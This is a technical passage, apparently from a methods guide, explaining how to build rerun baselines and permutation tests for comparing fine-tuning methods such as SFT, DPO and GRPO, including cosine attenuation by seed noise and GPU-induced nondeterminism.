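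A team that wants the baseline to include variation from the data sample can draw a new random sample from the same pool for each rerun. The samples should overlap as little as possible. If each contains most of the pool, the runs will agree partly because they saw the same examples, and the baseline agreement will be too high for a claim about the kind of data.

### A baseline holds for its base model

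All the reruns so far started from one base model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested how much the base model matters when the base models also differ only in their seed. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities. They fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on examples that mixed the two.

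The base models' pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed combinations after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the base models 14 times each, with a different data order each time, to separate the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in accuracy, but this figure is inflated because they chose the seven models to cover the full range of results. In a second experiment, with 43 randomly chosen base models fine-tuned ten times each, the pretraining seed explained 73.6%.

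The spread between fine-tuning runs depended on the base model. Fourteen runs from one base model scored between 31.5% and 35.5%, while 14 runs from another scored between 9.3% and 30.8%. A team that used the first model's spread to judge results on the second would mistake ordinary seed noise for a large effect.

These results concern accuracy, not the direction of the weight updates, and most come from an artificial task. The size of the update also depended on the base model. Across 276 of the base models, those that generalised better to the mixed combinations tended to change less during fine-tuning (the correlation between accuracy and total weight change was -0.40). Yang and Park also fine-tuned ten versions of Pythia-410M, a language model whose developers released several pretraining seeds. With the same recipe and fine-tuning seed, the versions' accuracy on questions that required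 combining two facts ranged from 30% to 54%. Some of that range could be fine-tuning noise, since each version was fine-tuned only once.

Adding more fine-tuning seeds can't make up for using a single base model. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, adding a model with a different base still improved accuracy after more seeds had stopped helping. Altaf's results on two models also support this, since unrelated data accounted for most of the above-chance overlap on Qwen but a minority of it on SmolLM2.

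To generalise beyond one base model, a team should repeat the whole comparison, including the reruns, on several models and compare the cosines obtained within each, rather than the updates themselves. Separately pretrained networks can represent the same feature with different neurons, so a low cosine between their updates would be little evidence that training affected them differently.

### DINO and MAE

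A rerun baseline sometimes supports a real difference between methods. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares image models by the visual features they use. For each class of image, the procedure splits one model's activations into ten "concepts", such as a bluejay's tail. It then fits a linear map from a second model's activations to the strength of each concept in each image, and correlates the predicted strengths with the real ones. The average correlation is close to 1 if the second model contains the same concepts.

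Kondapaneni and colleagues applied this to DINO and MAE, two vision transformers with the same architecture but different pretraining methods. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images, while DINO learns to give matching outputs for different views of the same image. They fine-tuned both models on photographs of birds at two seeds. In the last layer, the two DINO runs had an average similarity of 0.89, while DINO and MAE had a similarity of 0.80 at each seed.

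Changing the pretraining method therefore lowered similarity more than changing the fine-tuning seed did, and by the same amount both times. The two runs in each DINO–MAE pair had the same seed number. If that gave them the same data order, it would have made them more alike, so it can't explain their lower similarity.

The evidence is thin, with only one pair of DINO runs and two DINO–MAE pairs. Kondapaneni and colleagues don't report a similarity between two MAE runs, so the gap could arise because MAE is less repeatable than DINO. If their measure behaved like a cosine under the noise model, an MAE–MAE similarity of 0.80² / 0.89 ≈ 0.72 would be enough to explain the gap even if the two methods learned the same thing on average. A similarity close to 0.89 would make that explanation unlikely. The comparison also used only one pretrained checkpoint per method, so part of the gap could come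 from the pretraining seeds, as in Yang and Park's experiments.

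## How many runs a same-method baseline needs

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared the gap between DINO and MAE with the gap between two DINO runs. One pair gives only one distance, so it can't show how far a third run might have been from the first two. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained several runs of each recipe and asked whether fine-tuning moves a model farther from its base than reruns of the same recipe are from one another.

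### Building a rerun band

Their procedure works with any measure of distance between two models:

1. Fix the inputs and the measure before looking at any results.
2. Train k runs of one recipe, each with a new seed.
3. Measure the distance from the base model to each run, which gives k base-to-run distances.
4. Measure the distance between every two runs in the same way, which gives k(k - 1)/2 run-to-run distances. Their range, from smallest to largest, is the *rerun band*.
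5. Count the runs that lie farther from the base than any two runs lie from each other. These runs are outside the band.

Keeping the inputs identical takes care. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the prompt template of Llama-3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the answers to up to 37.6% of the prompts seemed to depend on the GPU, although only the date had changed.

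In step 2, hardware noise adds to the differences between seeds. When Chen and colleagues ran DPO twice with the same seed on one machine, the two runs agreed exactly for five training steps and then diverged.

### Features that are active together

The measure Chen and colleagues chose relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a short list of features from a large dictionary. A feature might respond to digits or to the word "by". Their dictionaries have 32,768 features, of which 50 are active at a time. The autoencoders were trained only on the base model, so the same dictionaries apply to every checkpoint.

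They gave each model 500 passages of general text and recorded the features active at the last token in layers 14 and 22. For each passage, they scored every pair of active features, one from each layer, by multiplying their strengths. If a digit feature has strength 3 in layer 14 and a whitespace feature has strength 2 in layer 22, the pair's score is 6. They kept the 2,000 highest scores per passage and averaged each pair's score over the passages. The 10,000 pairs with the highest averages are the edges of the model's *co-activation graph*. An edge shows that two features tend to be active together, but it doesn't show that one causes the other.

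The *edge-Jaccard distance* between two graphs with edge sets E and E′ is

D = 1 - |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|,

which is 0 if the graphs have the same edges and 1 if they share none. If x of the 10,000 edges differ, D = 2x / (10,000 + x), so a distance of 0.02 means that about 100 edges have given way to others.

### SFT, DPO and GRPO

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to write function calls, short commands that invoke software. Their supervised fine-tuning recipe used rank-16 LoRA, 900 examples and 29 steps. They then fixed the rules for interpreting the result and repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of autoencoders.

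| Recipe | Runs | Run-to-run distances | Base-to-run distances | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 4 of 4 |
| SFT, more seeds | 20 | 0.0298–0.0390 | 0.0571–0.0635 | 20 of 20 |
| SFT on all weights | 4 | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| SFT on Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
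| DPO, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO | 5 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

Pairs of LoRA SFT runs on Qwen differed in about 180 edges on average, and each run differed from the base model in about 306. Someone with a single run would attribute all 306 to SFT, although changing only the seed changes more than half as many. Still, every SFT run was well farther from the base than SFT runs were from each other. On Llama, the smallest base-to-run distance was 1.72 times the largest run-to-run distance.

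DPO's distances from the base are at the upper edge of its band, so a small difference can change whether a run counts as outside. Training for five times as many steps hardly changed the average distance, which was 0.0327, 0.0329 and 0.0342 at the three lengths. The band was also too narrow for a fair comparison with SFT, because all these DPO runs used the same example order. Chen and colleagues trained four more 29-step runs, each with a new order, and none fell outside their own band.

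The number of DPO runs that fell outside also depends on the measure. With four other measures on the 29-step runs, including two that don't use a dictionary, it ranged from zero to three out of four. All 20 LoRA SFT runs and all four full SFT runs fell outside with every measure.

The GRPO runs changed all the weights and differed in more than their seeds. Their lengths ranged from 100 to 300 steps, and one used a different reward. Their band is probably wider than one from runs that differed only in seed, so a result is less likely to fall outside it, and we learn less from a result inside it.

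A changed graph is also weak evidence of a changed mechanism. Chen and colleagues found 138 edges that SFT dropped but the base and every GRPO run kept, and 86 of these led to one feature that responds to digits, whitespace and markup. They also found that disturbing the layer-14 features that appeared only in the SFT graph changed the SFT model's output more than disturbing random features did, by 12 times on average or 3.5 times going by the median. But in the two tests out of three that gave a readable result, the effect of these features relative to features found only in the base graph was slightly smaller in the SFT model than in the base model. So SFT hadn't given these features a new role.

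### Any model could have been the odd one out

We want to know how likely it is that all k runs would fall outside the band if fine-tuning had no effect beyond run-to-run variation. Chen and colleagues express "no effect" as *exchangeability*, meaning that the base and the k runs behave like k + 1 draws whose labels we could shuffle without changing any probability.

A model is the odd one out if it lies farther from each of the others than any two of the others lie from each other. When all k runs fall outside the band, the base is the odd one out. Only one model can be the odd one out. If A and C both were, then for any third model G, A would be farther from G than C is, and C would be farther from G than A is, which is impossible.

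Under exchangeability, each of the k + 1 models has the same chance of being the odd one out. These chances add up to at most 1, so

p ≤ 1 / (k + 1).

Four runs can therefore give at best p ≤ 1/5, however far they are from the base. It takes 19 runs to reach 1/20, the conventional 5% threshold, and the 20-run SFT band reaches 1/21. With two runs, the limit is 1/3. Chen and colleagues ran into this limit with Tulu 3, a public Llama model whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Two reinforcement learning versions of it were 0.097 apart, and they were 0.042 and 0.094 from their DPO parent. The SFT stage had moved the graph by 0.331, but two reruns are too few to show that even a change of that size is significant at the 5% level.

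The argument above counts models rather than distances, so it holds however strongly the distances depend on one another. Distances that share a run do depend on one another. Four runs have six run-to-run distances, and if one run is unusual, three of the six change together and provide one piece of evidence rather than three. Counting distances would give 1/7 for four runs and 1/191 for 20 runs, which have 190 distances, and both figures would overstate the evidence.

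If the method has no effect, the probability that one particular run falls outside the band is at most 1/k. A run falls outside when model a lies farther from model b than any two models other than a lie from each other. There are k(k + 1) ways to choose a and b, all equally likely to satisfy this condition, and Chen and colleagues prove that at most k + 1 can satisfy it at once, which gives the limit of 1/k. On average, up to one run can fall outside, so DPO's 1 of 4 is unremarkable. Three or more of four could fall outside up to a third of the time, because a count that averages at most 1 can't reach 3 more often than that.

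### What a z-score of -17.8 adds

Chen and colleagues also report a z-score for an SFT checkpoint trained before the four reruns. Its similarity to the base was 17.8 standard deviations below the average similarity between two reruns. Under a normal distribution, a similarity that low would have a probability of around 10⁻⁷⁰.

The bound stays at 1/5 however extreme the z-score is. Suppose a fault replaces half the edges in one of the five models, chosen at random. Because the models are exchangeable, the faulty one is the base one time in five. The z-score is then extreme, and a worse fault would make it more so, but the chance is still one in five. To get a smaller probability from a z-score of -17.8, we would have to assume the shape of the distribution far beyond any observed distance, based on only six distances between four runs.

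A z-score can also come from the wrong comparison. In the base model, 1% of the active layer-22 features receive 42.7% of the total edge weight, which is 20 standard deviations above the average for graphs with shuffled weights. In a GRPO checkpoint, the share is 42.9%, and someone who had only that checkpoint might mistake the concentration for an effect of reinforcement learning.

Rounding can also inflate z-scores. An earlier draft by Chen and colleagues reported a z-score of -30.7 for a different similarity measure. They had stored the similarities to four decimals, and all 15 run-to-run values were 0.9989, 0.9990 or 0.9991, so the standard deviation mostly reflected the rounding. They withdrew the figure and now compute a z-score only if the spread between runs exceeds the precision of the stored values.

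The z-score measures the size of the change relative to the spread between runs, and a large change is easier to reproduce. The Llama experiment also strengthens the guarantee, because if the two experiments are independent and fine-tuning had no effect in either, the chance that all runs would fall outside in both is at most 1/25.

### The GPU that built the graphs

In the version that Chen and colleagues first submitted, none of the four DPO runs was outside the band at 12 steps, two were at 29 steps, and all four were at 60. They read this as an effect that grew with training. Later they rebuilt the base graph from the same weights, code, software libraries and text, and the new graph was at a distance of 0.0367 from the original.

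Job records suggested that the difference came from the GPU. Rebuilding four old graphs on the type of GPU that had produced them, an L40S or an A100, reproduced each one exactly. On a newer H200, the same models gave graphs 0.03 to 0.037 away from the originals. The original DPO comparison had used a base graph from an L40S and run graphs from A100s or H100s.

| DPO steps | Band, mixed GPUs | Base-to-run, mixed GPUs | Outside, mixed GPUs | Outside, H200 only |
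|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0294–0.0357 | 0.0327–0.0354 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 29 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0323–0.0365 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 60 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0340–0.0359 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

At 12 steps, the top of the band fell from 0.0357 to 0.0325, which left three runs just outside it. At 60 steps, the band stayed the same, but the smallest distance from the base fell from 0.0340 to 0.0317, which put it just inside the band. Chen and colleagues withdrew the claim that the effect grows with the number of steps. The GRPO count fell from 1 of 6 to 0 of 5, partly because one checkpoint no longer existed. The SFT results still held because the change was much larger than the artefact.

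Different GPU types give different results because software libraries choose different matrix-multiplication routines for each, and these add numbers in different orders. The GPUs' specialised multiplication units also round in undocumented ways that vary by generation. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications in 32-bit precision on an A100, an L40S and an H100. None gave identical results on all three. Where two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale.

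Rounding in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, is about 10,000 times coarser. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares BF16 with FP16, which is the same size but keeps more significant digits. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, changing the number of prompts processed together made the probability of the top token vary by 0.0033 in BF16 and 0.0007 in FP16. Rounding errors can reorder the edges near the 10,000-edge cutoff in a co-activation graph, and Chen and colleagues presume that they did.

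### Is the base just one more run?

The bound assumes that the base model is exchangeable with the runs, but every run starts from the base model, so it is not another draw from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the bound is conservative.

For ordinary distances, the noise model predicts that two runs will be farther from each other than from the base whenever their reliability is below 0.5. If the runs share no change, they are √2 ≈ 1.41 times as far from each other as from the base. The base is then the most central model and is almost never the odd one out. The band therefore tests whether the runs share more than half of their squared change, not whether they share any.

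Khan and colleagues' four plain runs of Laya would fail this test, even though their weight updates had an average cosine of 0.42, far above chance. A cosine is much more sensitive to a small shared change than a band of distances between reruns is.

The ratio of 1.41 should hold roughly for co-activation graphs too, because the number of edges that cross the cutoff grows in proportion to how far the edge weights move. But at 29 steps, the DPO runs were on average 0.0323 from each other and 0.0329 from the base, a ratio of 0.98. Taken at face value, this means DPO runs share about half of their squared change, even though they didn't clearly leave the band.

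Rounding error is another possible explanation. Any small change in the weights produces new rounding errors, so each graph, including the base's, may contain its own random errors. If these errors dominate, all the distances will be about equal and the base will behave like one more run. Consistent with this, rebuilding the untrained base on another GPU moved its graph by 0.0367, and no DPO run of any length moved it farther. Rounding error would also explain why training for five times as many steps made so little difference. Building every graph in 32-bit precision would test this. If rounding is the cause, DPO's distances should fall well below 0.03 and grow with training.

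Chen and colleagues checked whether DPO had moved the graph at all by requiring the graph's distance from the base to exceed the width of the SFT band, which they put at 0.0054. But a change of GPU would also pass this check, so it can't distinguish the effect of training from rounding differences.

The premise can also fail in the other direction. Suppose every run goes through a processing step that the base skips, such as merging the adapter into the weights or building the graph on a different GPU. The base could then be the outlier every time, even if training had no effect. The mixed-GPU comparison had this flaw. A sham run, which goes through the whole pipeline with a learning rate of zero, would expose such differences.

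### Inside the band

All five GRPO runs fell inside their band, but this doesn't show that GRPO leaves the graph unchanged. Every run could contain the same small change, hidden by the variation between runs. An estimate of this shared change would be more informative than a count of the runs inside the band. For Euclidean distances, the squared length of the shared change, ‖μ‖², is the average squared distance from the base to a run minus half the average squared distance between two runs.

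Training raised the model's accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling questions from 53% to about 89%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 21 to 50 points. But the graphs came from general text, not function-calling questions, so this doesn't show that GRPO can change a model's behaviour while barely changing its internals.

Chen and colleagues tried to close this gap by building graphs from function-calling prompts. The run-to-run distances on those prompts ranged from 0.18 to 0.33, some 25 times the spread on general text. SFT, at 0.29, fell inside that range, so the test could not detect SFT's effect and can't support any conclusion about GRPO. On general text, the GRPO runs varied little enough that a shift of 0.0023 would be detectable at two standard deviations. That is about a tenth of SFT's shift, so a change of SFT's size would have been visible.

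To claim that a method leaves a model essentially unchanged, a team must first choose a margin and then show that the change is smaller than it. *Testing for equivalence* (2018) describes a permutation method that runs two tests, one to rule out a difference above the upper margin and one to rule out a difference below the lower margin. Both tests use the same relabellings of the data because their results depend on each other.

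Chen and colleagues had registered a margin for comparing four GRPO runs at 300 steps, but one run did not reach 300 steps. In the other three, the average run-to-run distance and the average base-to-run distance were both 0.0373. The researchers did not claim equivalence. Even with a hundred runs, equal averages wouldn't mean that μ is zero, because under the noise model they imply a reliability of 0.5.

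### Two recipes with four runs each

A comparison between two recipes needs fewer runs. At 29 steps, the four SFT runs were 0.0571 to 0.0615 from the base and the four DPO runs were 0.0317 to 0.0356 from it, so the ranges don't overlap. If the recipe made no difference, any four of the eight runs would be equally likely to have the four largest distances. There are 70 ways to choose four runs from eight, and in two of them all four runs share a recipe, so the probability that the ranges wouldn't overlap is 2/70 = 1/35. This test needs no rerun band and uses the base only as a fixed point to measure from.

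The same count gives the bound of 1/(k + 1) when one group contains only the base model. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the general rule that the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of relabellings that give distinct results.

| Comparison | Fine-tuning runs | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| Base and 4 runs | 4 | 1/5 |
| Base and 19 runs | 19 | 1/20 |
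| 3 runs each of two recipes | 6 | 1/10 |
| 4 runs each | 8 | 1/35 |
| 5 runs each | 10 | 1/126 |

These are best cases. With four runs each, the second most extreme result has p = 2/35 ≈ 0.057, so one run on the wrong side makes the comparison miss the 5% threshold. With five runs each, any of the six most extreme results would pass. Estimating a recipe's average direction well is a separate problem, and can take several dozen runs if reliability is low.

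Testing each layer separately quickly weakens the guarantee against false positives. If a team compares four runs with four in each of 28 layers, it should expect up to 28/35 = 0.8 layers to reach a p-value of 1/35 by chance.

Chen and colleagues computed the figure of 1/35 for SFT and DPO after seeing the data, and it has another weakness. They used seeds 0 to 3 and the same seeding code for both recipes, so an SFT run and a DPO run with the same seed may have started from the same adapter values. If they did, the eight runs aren't fully exchangeable, and only swaps between two runs that share a seed are safe. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 arrangements and a bound of 2/16 = 1/8. The true probability is probably smaller, because a shared start would tend to make the two distances in a pair similar.

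The recipes also differ in learning rate, and SFT's was ten times DPO's. In Nikolich and colleagues' experiments, a tenfold change in learning rate with the same loss changed the size of the update about threefold. That is more than the difference between SFT and DPO here, where SFT's average distance from the base was 1.8 times DPO's. The comparison shows that these two recipes move the graph by different amounts, but the difference may have little to do with SFT and DPO as methods.

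### The same count for directions

These distances measure how far a run moved from the base but not its direction. Two methods could both move a model 0.035 from the base in opposite directions. They could also move it 0.03 and 0.06 in the same direction, and their ranges would be as disjoint as those of SFT and DPO. Supporting a claim that X works like A therefore requires cosines between updates or activation shifts, and the counting argument applies to those cosines too.

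With four runs each of methods A and B, there are 28 cosines: six between A runs, six between B runs and 16 between an A run and a B run. Let

T = mean within-method cosine - mean between-method cosine.

The next step is to divide the same eight runs into two groups of four in every possible way and compute T each time. Swapping the names of the groups doesn't change T, so there are 35 different divisions. The p-value is the share of these divisions, including the real one, with a T at least as large as the real T.

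Suppose methods A and B have two runs each. Two runs of the same method have a cosine of 0.4, and every A–B pair has a cosine of 0.1. For the real division, T is 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3. Each of the two other divisions puts an A run and a B run in each group, so the mean cosine is 0.1 within groups and 0.25 between groups, and T is 0.1 - 0.25 = -0.15. The real division has the largest T of the three, so p = 1/3.

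The test should shuffle the labels of the runs, not those of the 28 cosines. Shuffling cosines would allow about 30 million arrangements and could give a p-value below one in ten million from only eight training runs. Nearly all of these arrangements are impossible, such as one that labels the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) "same method" but the pair (1, 3) "different methods". Shuffling cosines also treats them as independent, although a single unusual run changes seven of them. Phipson and Smyth similarly advise geneticists to shuffle samples rather than genes, because genes, though far more numerous, depend on one another.

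Established tests for pairwise data follow this rule. The Mantel test, as *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) describes it, shuffles the units and recomputes the distances from them. *Statistical tests for group comparison of manifold-valued data* (2013) notes that a test of this type needs to compute each similarity only once, because relabelling regroups the same numbers. Testing all 35 divisions therefore takes almost no extra computation once the team has trained the runs.

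*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to transfer between traits. Its 30 animal traits form six groups of five, which gives 120 ordered pairs within groups and 750 between. The test statistic is the average transfer within groups minus the average between groups. There are too many possible assignments of traits to groups to try them all, so the paper compares the real one with 100,000 random assignments that keep the group sizes the same. The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of random assignments and b is the number that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. Adding 1 to b and m includes the real assignment and keeps the p-value above zero.

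A small p-value for T doesn't show that the methods move the model in different directions, because T can be positive on average when only the amount of noise differs. In the earlier example, the two methods have the same average direction but reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.81, so T would average 0.53 - 0.45 = 0.08. Comparing the between-method cosine with the geometric mean of the two within-method cosines, here 0.45, removes this bias.

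Starting adapters from the same initial weights affects cosines even more than distances, because it makes two methods look alike. If each seed appears once under each method, the team should swap method labels only within a seed. Four seeds allow only eight distinct divisions of the runs. A p-value below 5% requires six seeds per method, which allow 32.

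## How a comparison at one seed can name the wrong method

With one run each of X, A and B, the team in the opening example has too few runs to shuffle any labels. It has two cosines, 0.34 and 0.17, and its claim that X moved toward A rather than B rests on the difference between them:

D = cos(u_X, u_A) - cos(u_X, u_B) = 0.17.

Here u_X, u_A and u_B are the weight updates from the three runs. The team uses u_A and u_B as the directions in which methods A and B move the model, but each comes from a single noisy run. A claim about the methods concerns their average updates, μ_X, μ_A and μ_B, so the team needs to know cos(μ_X, μ_A) - cos(μ_X, μ_B). This difference can be zero or negative even when D is clearly positive.

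### How noise shrinks a cosine

Call cos(μ_X, μ_A) the *true cosine* of X and A. Multiplying out the product of one run of each gives

u_X · u_A = μ_X · μ_A + μ_X · ε_A + ε_X · μ_A + ε_X · ε_A.

If the noise in the two runs is independent, the last three terms average to zero. Noise therefore doesn't change the inner product on average, but it makes both updates longer. The reliability r_X is the share of the squared length that comes from μ_X, so u_X is about 1/√r_X times as long as μ_X. Dividing the inner product by the two longer lengths gives

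observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_X × r_A).

This is the formula for *attenuation*, the shrinking of a correlation by noise. Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, developed it for psychology, where two tests of the same person never give quite the same score. It applies here because a correlation is the cosine of two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's average. Spearman (1910) argued that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well someone measured two things as on the things themselves. He also reported much opposition to the formula.

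Suppose the true cosine of X is 0.6 with A and also 0.6 with B, and the reliabilities are 0.49 for X, 0.64 for A and 0.16 for B. The expected cosines are

X and A: 0.6 × √(0.49 × 0.64) = 0.6 × 0.56 ≈ 0.34

X and B: 0.6 × √(0.49 × 0.16) = 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.17.

The team found these two numbers. X is equally aligned with both methods, and A ranks higher only because its runs agree more closely across seeds.

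Other reliabilities would give the same two cosines with a different truth behind them. With X's reliability still at 0.49:

| Reliability of A | Reliability of B | True cosine of X and A | True cosine of X and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the last row, X is much closer to B, and a single run of each method would still name A.

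X's own reliability shrinks both cosines by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Rerunning only X, the method under study, would therefore not fix this problem. The team needs to rerun A and B, which it may have thought of as fixed reference points.

### Methods that look unrelated to everything

A method with low reliability has low cosines with all other methods, because √r multiplies each of them. If X has a reliability of 0.01, its expected cosine with any method is at most 0.1, even if the two have the same average direction and the other method is perfectly repeatable. The LoRA recipe in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* had a cosine of 0.026 between seeds. A different method with the same average update and reliability would also have a cosine of 0.026 with it, and a reader could easily conclude that the two methods had nothing in common.

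Short training can lower reliability because the noise has had less time to average out. Suppose every training step moves the weights by the same shared amount m plus noise of squared length s², which depends on the examples drawn for that step. After T steps, the shared part has squared length T²‖m‖². If the noise is independent between steps, it adds up like a random walk, to a squared length of only Ts². The reliability is then

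r = T‖m‖² / (T‖m‖² + s²).

If one step has a reliability of 0.001, then 30 steps have a reliability of 0.03 and 1,000 steps have 0.5. Two methods with the same average direction, one trained for 30 steps and the other for 1,000, would have an expected cosine of only 0.12. Real steps depend on one another, so these numbers are only an illustration.

In this calculation, the learning rate multiplies the shared part and the noise equally, so it doesn't affect reliability. But it matters for LoRA, because a small learning rate leaves the matrix A near its random starting values. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, cutting the learning rate from 5×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁷ lowered the cosine between seeds from 0.36 to 0.07. When all the weights can change, a smaller learning rate may raise reliability. If every run goes through the same examples once in tiny steps of plain gradient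 descent, each run adds up nearly the same gradients in a different order, so the runs should agree closely.

The same paper doesn't report how closely DPO runs agree with each other, so the cosine of about 0.06 between DPO and SFT is as hard to interpret as online GRPO's. If two DPO runs that started from the same adapter values but used different data orders had a cosine of only 0.004, noise in DPO alone could explain the 0.06, because √0.004 ≈ 0.06.

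A method has its own direction if its runs agree with one another but not with the runs of other methods. If its runs don't agree with one another, we can learn almost nothing about its direction from a low cosine with another method.

### X and A share a seed

The attenuation formula assumes that the noise in one run is independent of the noise in the other. When X and A share a seed, they may share adapter values and data order, and then the term ε_X · ε_A no longer averages to zero. Let ρ be the correlation between the two noises, which is the average of this product divided by the noises' typical lengths. The expected cosine becomes

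true cosine × √(r_X × r_A) + ρ × √((1 - r_X)(1 - r_A)).

Suppose all three methods have a reliability of 0.25. X and A used the same seed, so their noises have a correlation of 0.5, while B used a different seed.

| Pair | True cosine | Part from the methods | Part from shared noise | Observed cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and A, same seed | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| X and B, different seeds | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

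X's true cosine with B is four times its true cosine with A, yet its observed cosine with A is twice its observed cosine with B. Equal reliabilities don't prevent this error, but high ones do. At a reliability of 0.9, the observed cosines would be 0.23 for A and 0.72 for B, and the team would correctly name B.

Giving all three methods the same seed helps if the adapter's starting values are the main source of noise, because a shared start roughly preserves the true cosines. But a seed doesn't have the same effect in every method. Suppose X and A are both variants of SFT and read the same file in the same order, while B is a reinforcement learning method that generates its own answers. The noise correlation might then be 0.5 between X and A but only 0.1 between X and B. With a true cosine of 0.4 for both pairs and reliabilities of 0.25, the team would observe a cosine of 0.475 between X and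 A and 0.175 between X and B.

Runs can also share part of their training. *ACLArena* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on four domains in sequence, and computed an update after each stage by subtracting the base weights from the checkpoint. The update after the search stage had a cosine of about 0.57 with the updates after both later stages. The paper warns against reading this as similarity between tasks, since each later update contains the earlier ones. When it compared only the changes made within each stage, every cosine was within 0.004 of zero.

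*ACLArena* concludes that the four domains have essentially independent directions, but low reliability could produce the same result. If each stage's change had a reliability of 0.004, two stages with identical average directions would also have an expected cosine of 0.004. Running one stage twice from the same checkpoint, with two seeds, would show whether the changes repeat well enough to support the conclusion.

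### The ranking changes from seed to seed

Unequal reliability and shared noise both distort the expected cosine. A single cosine can also be far from its expected value if the seed noise lies in only a few directions.

Suppose A and B each give the same update at every seed, (0.8, 0.6) for A and (0.8, -0.6) for B. X's average update is (1, 0), so its true cosine with each is 0.8. The seed changes only the second coordinate of X's update, which is 0.5 at half of the seeds and -0.5 at the other half.

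| X's update | Cosine with A | Cosine with B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| (1, -0.5) | 0.45 | 0.98 |

The team will find a large difference at any seed, but at half of the seeds it will wrongly conclude that X is closer to A, and at the other half that X is closer to B. X's reliability is 0.8, so even a fairly repeatable method can look closer to A at one seed and closer to B at another. If noise of the same length were spread evenly over a million coordinates, both cosines would be 0.72 at nearly every seed.

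The risk of naming the wrong method depends on how much of the noise lies along the direction that separates A from B. For example, A might make answers longer and B might make them shorter. If X's runs vary in answer length, each run will seem to resemble whichever method is closer to it in length.

### Reversals in measured outcomes

Scores give clear examples of such reversals. But scores measure how well the trained models perform rather than the direction of their updates, so these examples don't show that the cosines would reverse too.

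Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to mathematics problems, using rank-32 LoRA for three rounds. One method, STaR, keeps the solutions whose final answer is correct. Another keeps those that agree with the majority of eight attempts, so it needs no answer key. For each model, Xu and colleagues divided the number of problems it could no longer solve after training by the number it had newly learned to solve. A ratio above 1 means the model lost more problems than it gained.

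| Training seed | Majority vote | STaR |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Second | 1.53 | 0.74 |
| Third | 1.33 | 0.45 |

Majority voting seems to do less damage than STaR at the first seed, but it does far more at the other two. Majority voting's accuracy rose by 4.0 points at the first seed and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points at the others, while STaR's rose by 5.6 to 6.9 points every time. Noise in the evaluation is unlikely to explain the difference between seeds, because each result used 128 sampled answers per problem. Re-evaluating an untrained model this way changed the status of only 0.8% of 1,163 problems.

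Three seeds are also too few to conclude that STaR is better. Pooling the problems from the two later seeds gives p = 0.0076, but Xu and colleagues don't rely on this result because pooling ignores the variation between training runs, which affects all the problems in a run together. If we shuffle the method labels across the six runs, three of the ten ways to divide them into two groups of three give a difference in average ratio at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.3.

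Majority voting was also unstable on a second benchmark, problems from the AIME competition, where it changed accuracy by +3.3, -1.5 and +0.7 points at three seeds. Only the first of these beats the 1.8 points that STaR gained in its single run there. Training on solutions from a stronger model raised accuracy by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points, so a comparison at any one seed would have shown that this method beat majority voting.

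Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek reasoning runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and they show how the effect of a seed can be mistaken for the effect of a recipe. The low run scored 35.6 on logic questions, compared with 54.0 and 56.2 for the others, and 41% of its answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 3% and 10%. If this had been the only run with a new dataset, the data would have appeared to lower the score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos say the control overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

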